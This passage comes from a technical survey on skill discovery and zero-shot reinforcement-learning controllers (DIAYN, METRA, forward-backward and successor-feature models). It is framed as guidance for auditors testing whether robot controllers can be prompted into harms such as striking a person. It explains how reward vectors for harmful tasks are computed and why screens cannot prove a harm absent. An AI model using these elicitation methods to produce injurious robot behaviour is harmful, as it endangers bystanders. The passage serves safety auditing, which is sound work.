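The number of skills can also be below the limit. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show a world with three states in which training finds only two skills, because a third would reduce the average distance. The same thing happens in the following hypothetical example. A robot can be on the left of a room, on the right, or in a doorway that it should keep clear. Its polytope is a triangle with these corners:

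| Policy | Left | Right | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stay right | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Seek the doorway | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If training uses the first two policies equally, their average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). Each policy has a KL divergence of 0.46 from this average, so the mutual information is 0.46. The doorway policy's divergence is only 0.14 because, like the average, it divides most of its time between the two sides. Giving all three policies equal probability would lower the mutual information to 0.33. Training therefore drops the doorway policy, however many labels are available.

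The doorway policy is still the best one for a reward for being in the doorway. It spends 20% of its time there, compared with 5% for either skill or for any random choice between them. An auditor who runs every stored skill would see a robot that mostly stays out of the doorway.

Some obvious repairs don't work. Training a separate policy to repeat each combination of state and action can miss the optimal policy for some rewards. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine give an example with three states and two actions in which none of these policies is optimal for a reward given in either of two states. Audits that test one harmful state at a time may have the same weakness. Including actions in the mutual information doesn't guarantee more corners either. In one example it found three out of six, the same number as without actions.

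*Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later presented a procedure that does reach every corner in theory. Each new skill maximises its Wasserstein distance from all mixtures of the earlier ones. (Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.) In the room, the third skill would be the doorway policy. But the procedure needs one round of training per corner, possibly over a million rounds in the world with ten states and four actions.

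### Missing from the list but cheap to learn

Somebody who can change the weights isn't restricted to the stored skills. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine consider a person who starts from an occupancy ρ and then receives a reward chosen to make adaptation as hard as possible. The person pays for two things: regret, which is the return lost compared with the best policy, and the KL divergence from the starting occupancy to the new one, which represents the effort of learning. The theorem is

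$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\|\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)}I(s;z)$$

where ρ* is the occupancy after adaptation, ρ⁺ is the best one for the reward, and all the occupancies must be possible for the body. The best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills, which one can obtain by drawing a random skill for each run. It may seem odd that pushing skills apart produces a good starting point. But the same optimisation also places their average so that the furthest policy is as near as possible, much as a town might site a fire station.

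In the room, the total cost is at most 0.46 for any reward. For the doorway reward, moving all the way to the doorway policy leaves no regret and brings the total cost to 0.14. The doorway policy, which training left out, is therefore the closest of the three corners to the average. More generally, no missing policy is further from the average than the stored skills are, so a behaviour's absence from the list isn't evidence that it would be hard to learn.

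"Cheap" has a special meaning here, because the theorem assumes that the learner can move directly through the space of occupancies and ignores how it collects data or changes the weights. The paper describes this as a very strong, hypothetical algorithm. A real learner has to find out by trial how each change in the weights affects where the robot goes.

The policy from which fine-tuning starts also matters. Yang, Zhou and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one learned skill, not from the average. They study the worst-case distance between a task's best occupancy and the closest skill, and show that mutual information alone doesn't ensure that this distance is small. In the room, the KL divergence from the doorway policy to either skill is 0.78, more than five times the divergence to the average. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore try fine-tuning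 both from the best single skill and from a policy that imitates the mixture.

Some practical evidence suggests that stored skills speed up later learning. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues took the highest-scoring DIAYN skill for each of three simulated bodies and fine-tuned it on the benchmark task. In every case, it learned faster than a network that started with random weights. Their comparison doesn't count pretraining, and an audit shouldn't either. Park, Rybkin and Levine left learned skills unchanged and trained a second controller to choose among them, which gave the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. All of these tasks were harmless, so how much stored skills speed up learning a harmful task remains to be measured.

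### How far the proofs carry over to neural networks

The limit of |S| skills doesn't constrain a real humanoid, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously and the number of states is effectively infinite. The proofs also assume that each skill has its own weights, but in practice all skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine say that this could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two, and that it is not yet known whether real networks learn fewer distinct skills. A hole might remove a harmful behaviour from the frozen controller or make it harder to reach by fine-tuning, and an auditor can't tell which from the theorem.

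The training objectives also differ from the theory. DIAYN's bonus for random actions can keep its skills away from the corners. In a simple grid world, its best solution divides the squares among the skills, and each skill spends equal time on each of its squares. METRA's controller leaves out part of the mutual information, so the proof about corners doesn't cover it directly. The selection effect probably still applies, since an objective that rewards distinctiveness gives little incentive to keep a behaviour that resembles a blend of the others.

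Two equally successful training runs can also store different skills. Yang, Zhou and colleagues drop the assumption about concyclic corners and describe a three-state case with five candidate skills, in which different sets of three achieve the same mutual information. One set contains two nearly identical skills. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests after retraining, even if the training score hasn't changed.

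Even within one run, the meaning of z can change. Park, Oh and colleagues found that the same vector produced different paths at different stages of METRA's training, because the network and φ were both still changing. A list of skills therefore applies only to the saved version of the network that the auditor tested. The same vector also produced different paths when the researchers moved the robot's starting position after training, because the robot had always started from the same point and the controller had come to rely on the robot's absolute position. GenDa reduces the first problem by relabelling old runs with the current φ, and the second by hiding some location information from the controller.

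Some networks also divide z into components, which multiplies the number of behaviours. In *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024), each component controls one part of the state. The paper's example is a car's speed, steering and headlights. If each had five settings, the controller would have 125 combined skills. An auditor could test every setting separately in 15 runs without ever seeing the car drive fast with its headlights off.

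## How a zero-shot model turns a request into a policy

A zero-shot model uses a short calculation to turn a reward, a pose or a recording into the vector z, whereas skill discovery labels behaviours but provides no rule for finding the label that suits a task. The zero-shot calculation is the same for a harmful reward, so an auditor can try harmful requests in a simulator before anyone makes them on a robot.

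### Predicting feature totals

A feature is a number computed from a state, such as the height of the pelvis, and φ(s) is the list of all the features of state s. A policy's successor features are the discounted totals of these numbers that it meets, on average, after taking action a in state s:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\Big]$$

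Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^{\top}z$, where z holds the weights. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_{t+1})^{\top}z\Big]=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}z$$

Q is the action value, the expected return from taking action a and then following the policy. The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

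Suppose the two features are pelvis height in metres and forward speed in metres per second. With γ = 0.98, the discount weights add up to 50. A policy that stands with its pelvis at 0.8 metres has discounted feature totals of (40, 0), and one that walks at 1 metre per second with its pelvis at 0.75 metres has totals of (37.5, 50). If z weights the features by (1, 0.5), standing scores 40 and walking scores 62.5. If z changes to (1, −0.5), standing still scores 40, but walking scores 12.5. The totals don't depend on z, so neither policy has to run again to get its new score.

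The model also needs a good policy for every z. Its networks therefore take z as an extra input, and the policy picks the action with the highest value:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\;\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

Training draws random vectors and alternates between moving ψ towards the totals that the current policy collects and moving the policy towards the action with the highest value according to ψ. A humanoid has too many possible actions to compare one by one, so a separate network learns to output the best one. If both ψ and the policy converge, each policy takes the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) uses this argument to show that the model then has an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of its features.

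That guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. With pelvis height as the only feature, a user can ask for the pelvis to be as high or as low as possible, but not to stay at half a metre. Touati and colleagues found the same problem in a maze, where using the x and y coordinates as features couldn't produce policies for reaching a chosen point.

But a few well-chosen features can specify many behaviours. On a ring of n positions, for example, the two features could be the cosine and sine of the position's angle. Setting z to the features of the target gives a reward that peaks at the target and falls off on both sides, so two features are enough to reach any of the n positions. An auditor therefore can't infer from a short feature list that the model has few behaviours.

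### Fitting a reward to the features

Users rarely express a reward in the model's own features, so the model looks for the weighted sum closest to it. It minimises the average squared error over ρ, the distribution of states in the training data:

$$z=\arg\min_{z'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\phi(s)^{\top}z')^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\,z=\mathbb{E}[r\phi]$, and therefore

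$$z=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\phi\phi^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r\phi]$$

The second factor averages the features, weighting each state by its reward. The first corrects for overlap between features, because the average alone counts the same evidence twice if, for example, pelvis height and head height rise together.

To compute z, an auditor needs the network that produces the features, a sample of states from the training data, and the reward in each state. The calculation doesn't require actions, complete recordings or a robot. The matrix doesn't depend on the reward, so the auditor can invert it once and reuse the inverse for thousands of harm rewards. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states per task, with 50 features in most of their environments.

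A sample of that size can miss rare events. If one training state in 10,000 has a fist moving fast at head height, a random sample of 10,000 states has about a 37% chance of containing no such state. In that case, every reward in the sample is zero, so z is the zero vector and the auditor hasn't requested a punch. The auditor should check how many states in the sample earn the reward before recording the resulting behaviour as a failed attempt.

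### Learning the features and the predictions together

Successor features leave open where φ comes from. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), Touati and Ollivier introduced the FB representation, which learns features and predictions from a single objective. It approximates the successor measure M, the unnormalised occupancy after a given state and action, by a product of two networks:

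$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(ds'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

F describes what follows a state and action, and B describes the ways of reaching a state s′. If their dot product is large, the policy visits s′ often compared with how common s′ is in the training data.

To value a reward, multiply it by the visits and add up. F doesn't depend on s′, so it moves outside the integral:

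$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)=\int r(s')\,M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}[r(s')B(s')]$$

Call the last factor $z_r$. The formula gives the value of reward r under every policy in the family, including the policy that $z_r$ itself selects. That policy's value is $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$, which is exactly the quantity it maximises when it picks an action. It is therefore optimal for r, which justifies the inference rule given earlier:

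$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)B(s)]$$

This rule requires no matrix inversion, because it follows directly from the factorisation of M and doesn't fit the reward to features. The average must be over ρ because the approximation of M is relative to ρ. An auditor who samples states from a different simulator run, where crouching is twice as common, will get a different vector for the same reward. It is therefore worth asking the developer for the original states, or at least a representative sample.

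The two networks also predict where a policy will go. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* derives the ratio between the time a policy spends in a state and that state's share of the training data:

$$\frac{d^{\pi_z}(s)}{\rho(s)}\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}[F(s_0,a_0,z)]^{\top}B(s)$$

If the dot product is 150 and γ is 0.98, the policy should visit the state three times as often as it appears in the training data. An auditor can calculate this ratio for many vectors without simulating their policies, although any errors in the networks carry over to the estimate.

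The policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the factorisation is exact, and no humanoid model has an exact one. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that in a finite world, an exact factorisation needs at least as many features as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A body with continuous states and actions would need infinitely many features. A poor result for a harm reward may therefore mean only that the inference missed a better vector.

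### The training loss, term by term

The loss comes from a consistency condition. Future visits to s′ equal the chance of arriving there at the next step, plus γ times the visits from the next step onwards. Write $m_z(s,a,s')$ for the product of F and B, and $a_{t+1}$ for the action that the policy picks in the next state. FB training measures how far m is from satisfying the condition:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(s_t,a_t,s')-\gamma\,\bar m_z(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},s')\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]+\text{const}$$

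In the first term, s′ is a stored state drawn at random, usually unrelated to the current step. The term penalises any difference between the visits to s′ that the model predicts from the current step and the discounted visits it predicts from the next state. The bar marks a prediction from slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from moving with every adjustment.

With only the first term, the model could minimize the loss by setting F and B to zero. The second term prevents this by lowering the loss when the model predicts many visits to $s_{t+1}$, the state that actually came next. It comes from the full squared error, which contains the probability of moving to s′ divided by the density of s′ in the data. Averaging over random stored states weighted by that ratio is the same as averaging over real next states, so training never has to calculate the probability or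 the density.

Touati and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the average of $BB^{\top}$ close to the identity matrix. Otherwise, training could double $F$ and halve $B$ without changing their product. The policy network is trained to choose actions that make $F^{\top}z$ large.

No term in the training objective contains a reward or any information about which states are dangerous. The data and the random choice of z determine what the model learns, as does the pull towards recorded human movement in most humanoid versions.

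F, B and the policies all change during training, and each depends on the others. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts which states the fixed policy that collected the data will visit, then improves on that policy once. In small test worlds, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller than those of FB. Across ten simulated control domains, its zero-shot scores were 24% higher on average, even though it doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

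They also describe a check that an auditor could adapt. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so an exact model would return the same policy. But in the inference rule, the constant adds a multiple of the average of B to the vector. "One point for a kick, otherwise zero" and "zero for a kick, otherwise minus one" define the same task, but if kicks are rare, the second vector may consist almost entirely of that average. An auditor should try both versions before concluding that the reward doesn't produce a kick.

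### Goals and demonstrations

A goal is a reward concentrated on one state, g. Let the reward be 1/ρ(g) at g and zero elsewhere. The average then contains a single term, the two factors of ρ(g) cancel, and

$$z=B(g)$$

A user who wants a pose needs only to run one state through B, without labelling rewards or using stored data. For ordinary successor features, the vector comes from fitting a reward concentrated on that state.

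The rule extends to demonstrations. Suppose a clip contains the states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and let the reward for each state be its share of the clip divided by its share of the training data. Substituting this into the inference rule gives the average of the goal vectors:

$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(s_i)$$

This average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a user who cares about the order has to compute a vector for each short stretch of the clip and send the vectors in turn. The policy also maximises total reward rather than matching the clip's proportions. If a clip is half standing and half crouching, and the training data is 40% standing and 10% crouching, the reward is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for standing and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for crouching. If the model fits this reward well, the robot gets the most reward by crouching all the time. A harmless clip can therefore produce a behaviour that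 makes up only a small part of the clip.

Errors in the request and errors in the robot's sensors have different effects. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added random noise to the inputs of different parts of an FB model that controlled a simulated walker. Noise in B's input made the model misidentify the task, while noise in the input to F and the policy made it misidentify the current state. If a prompt fails on the physical robot, replaying the same z in simulation would help show which kind of error caused the failure.

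### Which features the other methods use

Other zero-shot methods keep most of this machinery but replace the features, which changes the requests they handle well.

*Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) introduces HILP, which arranges states so that the distance between two feature vectors approximates the number of time steps needed to travel between the states. METRA uses the same distance, but HILP learns it from existing recordings. HILP then trains a policy for each direction z to move as far as possible that way. To reach a goal, a user can point z from the features of the current state to those of the goal, so the method favours requests to get somewhere or move something. The distances cannot always be exact. For example, if three rooms are each one step from a hall and two steps from each other, no arrangement of points reproduces all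 the distances, because the hall would have to be the midpoint of every pair of rooms.

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, start from the fact that the visits of every possible policy satisfy the same linear equations. One can therefore write them all as

$$M^{\pi}=\Phi w^{\pi}+b$$

where Φ and b are the same for every policy and only the weights w differ. In their example with two states and two actions, two weights describe every policy. Training uses policies that pick a random but fixed action in each state, so no family of rewards shapes the basis. When a request arrives, the method searches for the weights that give the highest return without making any visit count negative. In principle this favours no kind of reward, but it costs more per request than an average, and in continuous worlds the method also has to learn a policy from the resulting values.

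*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) separates the features that control the body from those that define tasks. Each set learns to predict the other's future values under the current policy, and z comes from the regression rule above. Only the task features limit which rewards a user can express, so an auditor should check what inputs they receive. Touati and colleagues mention an FB model in which F received camera images but B received only the agent's position. The model could represent any reward that depended on position, but no others.

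Regularised latent dynamics prediction (RLDP) learns features that predict the features of the next few states, given the actions taken. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found that with this objective alone, the features of different states became increasingly alike, so a weighted sum of them could express fewer rewards. They added a penalty that keeps the features diverse. RLDP learns its features without guessing about actions missing from the data, so it should suit narrow datasets. It beat its rivals on five of six locomotion tasks with such datasets. On a simulated humanoid, it did better than they did at raising the arms and lying on the ground, but every method did poorly at crawling and rotating.

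Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues compared four of these methods using the same architecture and similar tuning:

| Request | FB | HILP | RLDP | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement rewards, from state readings (out of 1,000) | 648 | 620 | 610 | 661 |
| Movement rewards, from camera images (out of 1,000) | 456 | 391 | 526 | 629 |
| Simulated ant reaches goals in mazes, from state readings (success, mean of five datasets) | 56% | 40% | 39% | 50% |
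| Arm moves one cube, from state readings (success) | 50% | 74% | 20% | 34% |
| Arm handles two cubes, from state readings (success) | 3% | 20% | 4% | 4% |

HILP's strength with objects and FB's in mazes suggest where to begin testing each, but these tendencies can reverse. When the arm used camera images, HILP moved one cube in 56% of trials and FB in 62%. RLDP's advantage on narrow data also didn't hold in the mazes and cubes, even though their recordings cover few situations too.

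Results for a single behaviour vary even more. Agarwal and colleagues report that FB scored 206 for making a simulated walker flip, against 641 for their own method. Jajoo and colleagues used the same collection of exploratory data but 512 features instead of 128, and FB scored 977 against 621. An auditor who inferred from the first result that FB models are bad at flips would be wrong about the second model. The training method can help an auditor decide the order of tests, but it's weak evidence that a particular model lacks a behaviour.

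### Behaviours that no sum of rewards picks out

Everything so far assumes that a request is a reward added up over time. Suppose a robot in a single state can lunge left or right, and somebody wants it to do each half the time, at random, so that a bystander can't tell which way to dodge. If p is the probability of a left lunge, the expected reward per step is

$$p\,r_{\text{left}}+(1-p)\,r_{\text{right}}$$

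This is a straight line in p, so it is highest when the policy always goes left or always goes right. If the rewards are equal, every value of p ties, and training doesn't favour one half. Entropy, which measures unpredictability, is highest at one half, but it isn't a sum of rewards. Matching the proportions of a demonstration is another objective that isn't a sum of rewards.

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, use this one-state world to show that standard FB can miss such behaviours. Their version, soft FB, adds an entropy bonus during training. In the lunging example, the best policy then has

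$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}})}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. The family now contains both random and nearly deterministic policies.

The length of z controls how random the policy is. After rescaling, all vectors lie inside a ball, with the uniformly random policy at the centre and nearly deterministic policies close to the surface. An auditor who samples only the surface, as would be natural for BFM-Zero, would miss most of a soft model's random behaviours.

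With exact training, soft FB contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best policy that reacts only to the current state, for any smooth function of occupancy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable vector z exists but gives no formula for it, so the user has to search over z and score each candidate with the model's predicted visits. Objectives that depend on the order of events can't be expressed this way, because occupancy doesn't record order.

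Standard FB models may not be safe from these requests, because someone who has one vector for lunging left and another for lunging right can toss a coin before each lunge to choose which one to use.

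## Screening harmful tasks from the learned features

With the feature network and a sample of training states, an auditor can screen hundreds of harmful tasks without running the controller. Few rewards for harmful tasks are exact weighted sums of a model's features, so the regression that computes z usually leaves part of the reward unexplained. The size of that part suggests how faithfully the model can represent the task. The regression is standard, but nobody seems to have published a trial of it as a safety screen.

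### What the features leave out

The auditor first writes the harm as a reward, for instance one point for a fast fist at head height. The regression returns z, and φ(s)ᵀz is the reward that the model will actually pursue. The unexplained share measures how far the two rewards differ:

$$u(r)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\phi(s)^{\top}z)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)^2\big]}$$

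At zero, the features reproduce the reward exactly. At one, they capture none of it.

FB models need an extra step because their inference rule contains no regression. Han and colleagues explain that B induces the features φ(s) = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B(s), and that the policy for z maximises the reward φ(s)ᵀz. When z = E[rB], that reward is closer to r than any other weighted sum of B's entries, so the same share applies. Han and colleagues' model also supports rewards for object positions and contacts, so an auditor could screen it for damage to objects as well as for dangerous movements.

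The auditor should fit z on one set of states and measure the share of the reward it explains on another. If the same 1,000 states were used for both, a regression with 256 features would appear to explain about a quarter of a reward unrelated to those features. With 100,000 states, the number Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach used for inference, this false fit shrinks to about a quarter of one per cent.

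### A person in room C

Suppose a robot stands at a hub, H, and can move once, to room A, B or C. The rooms are absorbing, meaning the robot never leaves the one it enters. Room C holds a person. The four states are equally common in the training data, and the model has two features. Feature 1 is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, while feature 2 is 1 in B and C.

The harm reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, so

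$$\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]=\begin{pmatrix}1/4&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\phi]=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1/4\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The fitted reward is 1/2 in both B and C. This is off by 1/2 in each room, so the average squared error is (1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 1/8. The average squared reward is 1/4, so the unexplained share is (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2.

B and C have identical features, so every z gives them the same value, and the robot's choice between them depends on how it breaks ties. If ties break towards B, no z sends the robot to C. If they break towards C, an innocent request for B sends the robot to the person, because it produces the same z as the harmful request.

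| Reward | z | Unexplained share | Robot goes to (ties favour B) | Robot goes to (ties favour C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in A | (1, 0) | 0 | A | A |
| 1 in B | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | B | C |
| 1 in C | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | B | C |
| 1 in B and in C | (0, 1) | 0 | B | C |
| 1 in B, −1 in C | (0, 0) | 1 | all three rooms tie | all three rooms tie |

In the last row, a careful user wants the robot in B and away from the person. The two rewards cancel, so z is zero. A real model estimates z from a sample, so it would rarely get exactly zero, and many models then rescale z to a fixed length. If the sample contains more B states than C states, the request becomes "go to B or C", and if it contains more C states, it becomes "go to A".

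Trained networks don't have a tie-breaking rule either, so small errors in their predictions decide between B and C. Those errors can change when the developer retrains the model.

A small unexplained share doesn't prove that a request will work. If the reward is 1 in room B and 1.2 in room C, the share is below 1% and the best policy goes to C, but the model doesn't distinguish the two rooms. A request with a large share may also succeed. On the ring from the previous section, with 100 positions and the sine and cosine of the angle as features, a reward for standing at one position has an unexplained share of 98%. The fitted reward still peaks at that position, so the robot goes there.

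The share can therefore help rank harms for testing, but it can't show whether any of them is reachable. Harms with a small share are good ones to test first, because the model optimises nearly the right reward and the request will often work. For harms with a large share, the formula is a poor guide to what the robot will do, so they need a wider range of tests. The auditor should also compare each harm's vector with the vectors for ordinary requests. In the hub, this would show that "go to B" and "go to the person" are the same request.

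The unexplained share also depends on how the auditor writes the reward. Adding one point to the reward in every state leaves the task unchanged, but it lowers the share in the hub from 50% to 21%. To avoid this, the auditor can fit a constant along with the features and divide by the variance of the reward instead of its average square. Both versions of the hub reward then have a share of two thirds.

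### Three ways to fall short

The unexplained share covers only one of the reasons why a policy might earn less than the best possible return. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Reward error comes from replacing the requested reward with one that the features can express, as when the hub model treats B and C alike.
- Inference error comes from the step that turns a reward into a policy. A model that stores only ten policies, for example, may have none that suits the request.
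- Approximation error comes from networks that have learned their predictions imperfectly.

For successor features, they consider a model that has learned n policies, each the best one for a set of weights w_i. At each state it takes the action that looks best under any of these policies, a procedure called generalised policy improvement (GPI). Its worst shortfall in action value, over all states and actions, obeys

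$$\|Q_r^*-Q_r^{\pi}\|_\infty\le C_1\min_i\|z-w_i\|+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\|r-\phi^{\top}z\|_\infty+C_2\max_i\|\psi_i-\tilde\psi_i\|_\infty$$

The terms are, in order, the inference, reward and approximation errors. The tilde marks the network's learned values, as opposed to the true ones. Universal successor features, the kind in the previous section, have a policy for every z, so the first term disappears.

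For FB the bound is

$$\|Q_r^*-Q_r^{\pi}\|_\infty\le C_3(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)+C_4\big(\|F-\tilde F\|_\infty+\|F^{\top}B-\tilde F^{\top}\tilde B\|_\infty\big)$$

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the gaps between a policy's actual visits and those that even the ideal F and B would predict, with ε₁ for the ideal policy and ε₂ for the learned one. Di Ventura and colleagues count both as inference error. The second bracket is approximation error.

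Touati and colleagues note that with a finite number of features, FB guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of B's entries. The FB bound has no reward term, and the loss on other rewards appears instead as inference error.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors in Four Rooms, a simulated grid with 104 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. It is small enough for them to calculate every term exactly. For successor features, each feature marks a block of cells, much as the hub's second feature marks B and C. Nine features give blocks of 4 by 4 cells, and 104 features give every cell its own. They found the following as the number of features grew:

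| Method | Reward error | Inference error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Falls to zero | Rises if the number of policies is fixed | Smallest of the three methods |
| Universal successor features | Falls to zero | None | Larger, and rises |
| FB | None | Largest part of the error, but falls | Larger, and rises |

The total error was similar for all three methods, so when a design removes one kind of error, another kind mostly replaces it. This limits the screen, since universal successor features with 104 features fully explain every reward but can still produce a poor policy because the network has more to learn.

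Errors also grew when the test task was far from the tasks used in training. For universal successor features and FB, this appears as approximation error, which the unexplained share doesn't measure. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer chose the training vectors. Zheng and colleagues follow a common practice of drawing half at random and computing the other half from stored states. A model trained this way has been trained to reach poses like those in its data, so it may be more reliable at reaching a harmful pose than at optimising an unusual mixture of rewards.

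### Why these bounds can't show that a harm is absent

The bounds put an upper limit on how far the model's return on a task falls below the best possible return. If the limit is small for a harmful task, the model will perform that task almost optimally when asked, so the bound could in principle show that a harm is present. If the limit is large, the model might succeed or fail. To show that a harm is absent, an auditor would need an upper limit on the harm that any z can produce.

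With a discount factor of 0.95, going to C from the hub earns 0.95/0.05 = 19 points. The largest reward error is 1/2, so by the same reasoning the loss of return from the hub is at most 2 × 0.5/0.05 = 20, which is more than the robot can earn from there. The actual loss is 19 if ties break towards B and zero if they break towards C, and both are within the bound.

The FB bound is no tighter. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the same discount factor, Di Ventura and colleagues' proof gives C₃ = 61. The discounted visits after any action add up to 20, so the largest possible return is 20. Once ε₁ reaches a third of a visit, the bound allows a loss of the whole return. An auditor couldn't calculate the bound for a humanoid, because it uses the worst error over every state and action.

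A policy that seriously injures someone can also look harmless because its return is low. Suppose a policy strikes someone once and earns one point, while the best policy for that reward keeps striking and earns 20. The first policy's return is 95% below the best, despite the injury.

The bounds also apply only to the vector z that the inference formula returns. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* argues for an extra step that searches the family for better policies, so a harmful task that fails at one z may succeed at another. The calculation leaves out harms that can't be written as a reward for a state, such as the randomised lunge that Bagatella and colleagues' method can represent.

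### The 2026 challenge to FB

The optimality proof in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* assumes an exact factorisation. Zheng and colleagues ask whether training can find one, and in their ICML abstract they call FB's training objective and learning behaviour "mysterious".

They first argue that a model with too few features makes arbitrarily large errors for some rewards. The proof uses a non-zero reward that produces z = 0, as the careful request in the hub did. The model then predicts a value of zero, whatever the task's true value. The error has no limit only because the reward can be scaled up, which doesn't change the task or make the robot behave any worse. The important problem for an audit is that the vector contains no information about the request.

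Their second argument is about convergence. Standard proofs show that each training update brings any two sets of predictions closer together by a fixed factor. But rotating an FB model's F and B in the same way leaves their product unchanged, so the original and rotated models make identical predictions. Each policy depends on F and z, and z hasn't rotated, so the two models may choose different actions. Their next updates can then differ despite the identical predictions. This rules out the standard proof, but Zheng and colleagues say FB might still converge for some other reason.

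They trained FB in a world much like the hub, with one starting state and two absorbing ones. They gave it nine features, one for each pair of state and action, so a lack of features couldn't explain a failure. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in its predicted visits was still about 0.04. One-step FB, their simpler alternative, had errors below one ten-millionth after 40,000 steps. FB also failed to converge when they changed the learning rate, the randomness of the policy, the type of network and the training loss, and in a second world with five states.

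This is good evidence that FB training can converge to the wrong solution, but the comparison exaggerates the practical difference. One-step FB has an easier target, because it has a single fixed policy instead of a family of changing ones. FB's policies were also close to the best ones, with an average KL divergence of about 0.01, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

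The benchmark results are mixed too. One-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of ten simulated domains. On a four-legged robot it scored 645 to FB's 246, but in five domains the gap was small compared with the variation between training runs. FB did better on a two-legged walker (400 to 379) and in a maze with teleporters. Zheng and colleagues also tested one-step FB with 25 to 512 features and found no consistent improvement from adding more. A developer could therefore add features to lower the unexplained share without making the controller more capable.

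FB's inventors don't seem to have published a direct reply, but Touati and colleagues had already conceded part of the argument in 2023, when they wrote that an exact solution for a continuous body needs infinitely many features. They argued for FB more from its results, since with good training data it reached 85% of the score of controllers trained with the task's reward.

Di Ventura and colleagues note that one-step FB can miss the optimal policy even if the data cover every state and action, because it improves on the recorded behaviour only once. A harm that requires several coordinated departures from that behaviour might therefore be harder to obtain from a one-step model, though nobody has tested this.

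Anyone repeating the comparison also has to choose the settings. *SUAF* (2026), a later study that reran one-step FB, found that the one-step FB paper and its released code disagree. For one group of tasks, the paper lists a two-layer network for B with 512 units per layer and a normalisation step turned off, while the code uses three layers of 256 units with that step turned on. *SUAF* follows the code. An auditor should do the same and take the features from the saved model, because a network rebuilt from the paper's description could give different shares.

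If an FB model fails to carry out a harmful request, the cause may be unfinished or unstable training, and a model retrained on the same data with the same number of features might succeed.

### Which features cover the most tasks

The hub model fails because it uses a feature to mark B and C together. Two better features would have been enough to tell all three rooms apart. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) works out which features give the best average performance when the tasks aren't known in advance. The same features are best for all three kinds of random task it considers: reaching one state, collecting rewards spread over every state, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random.

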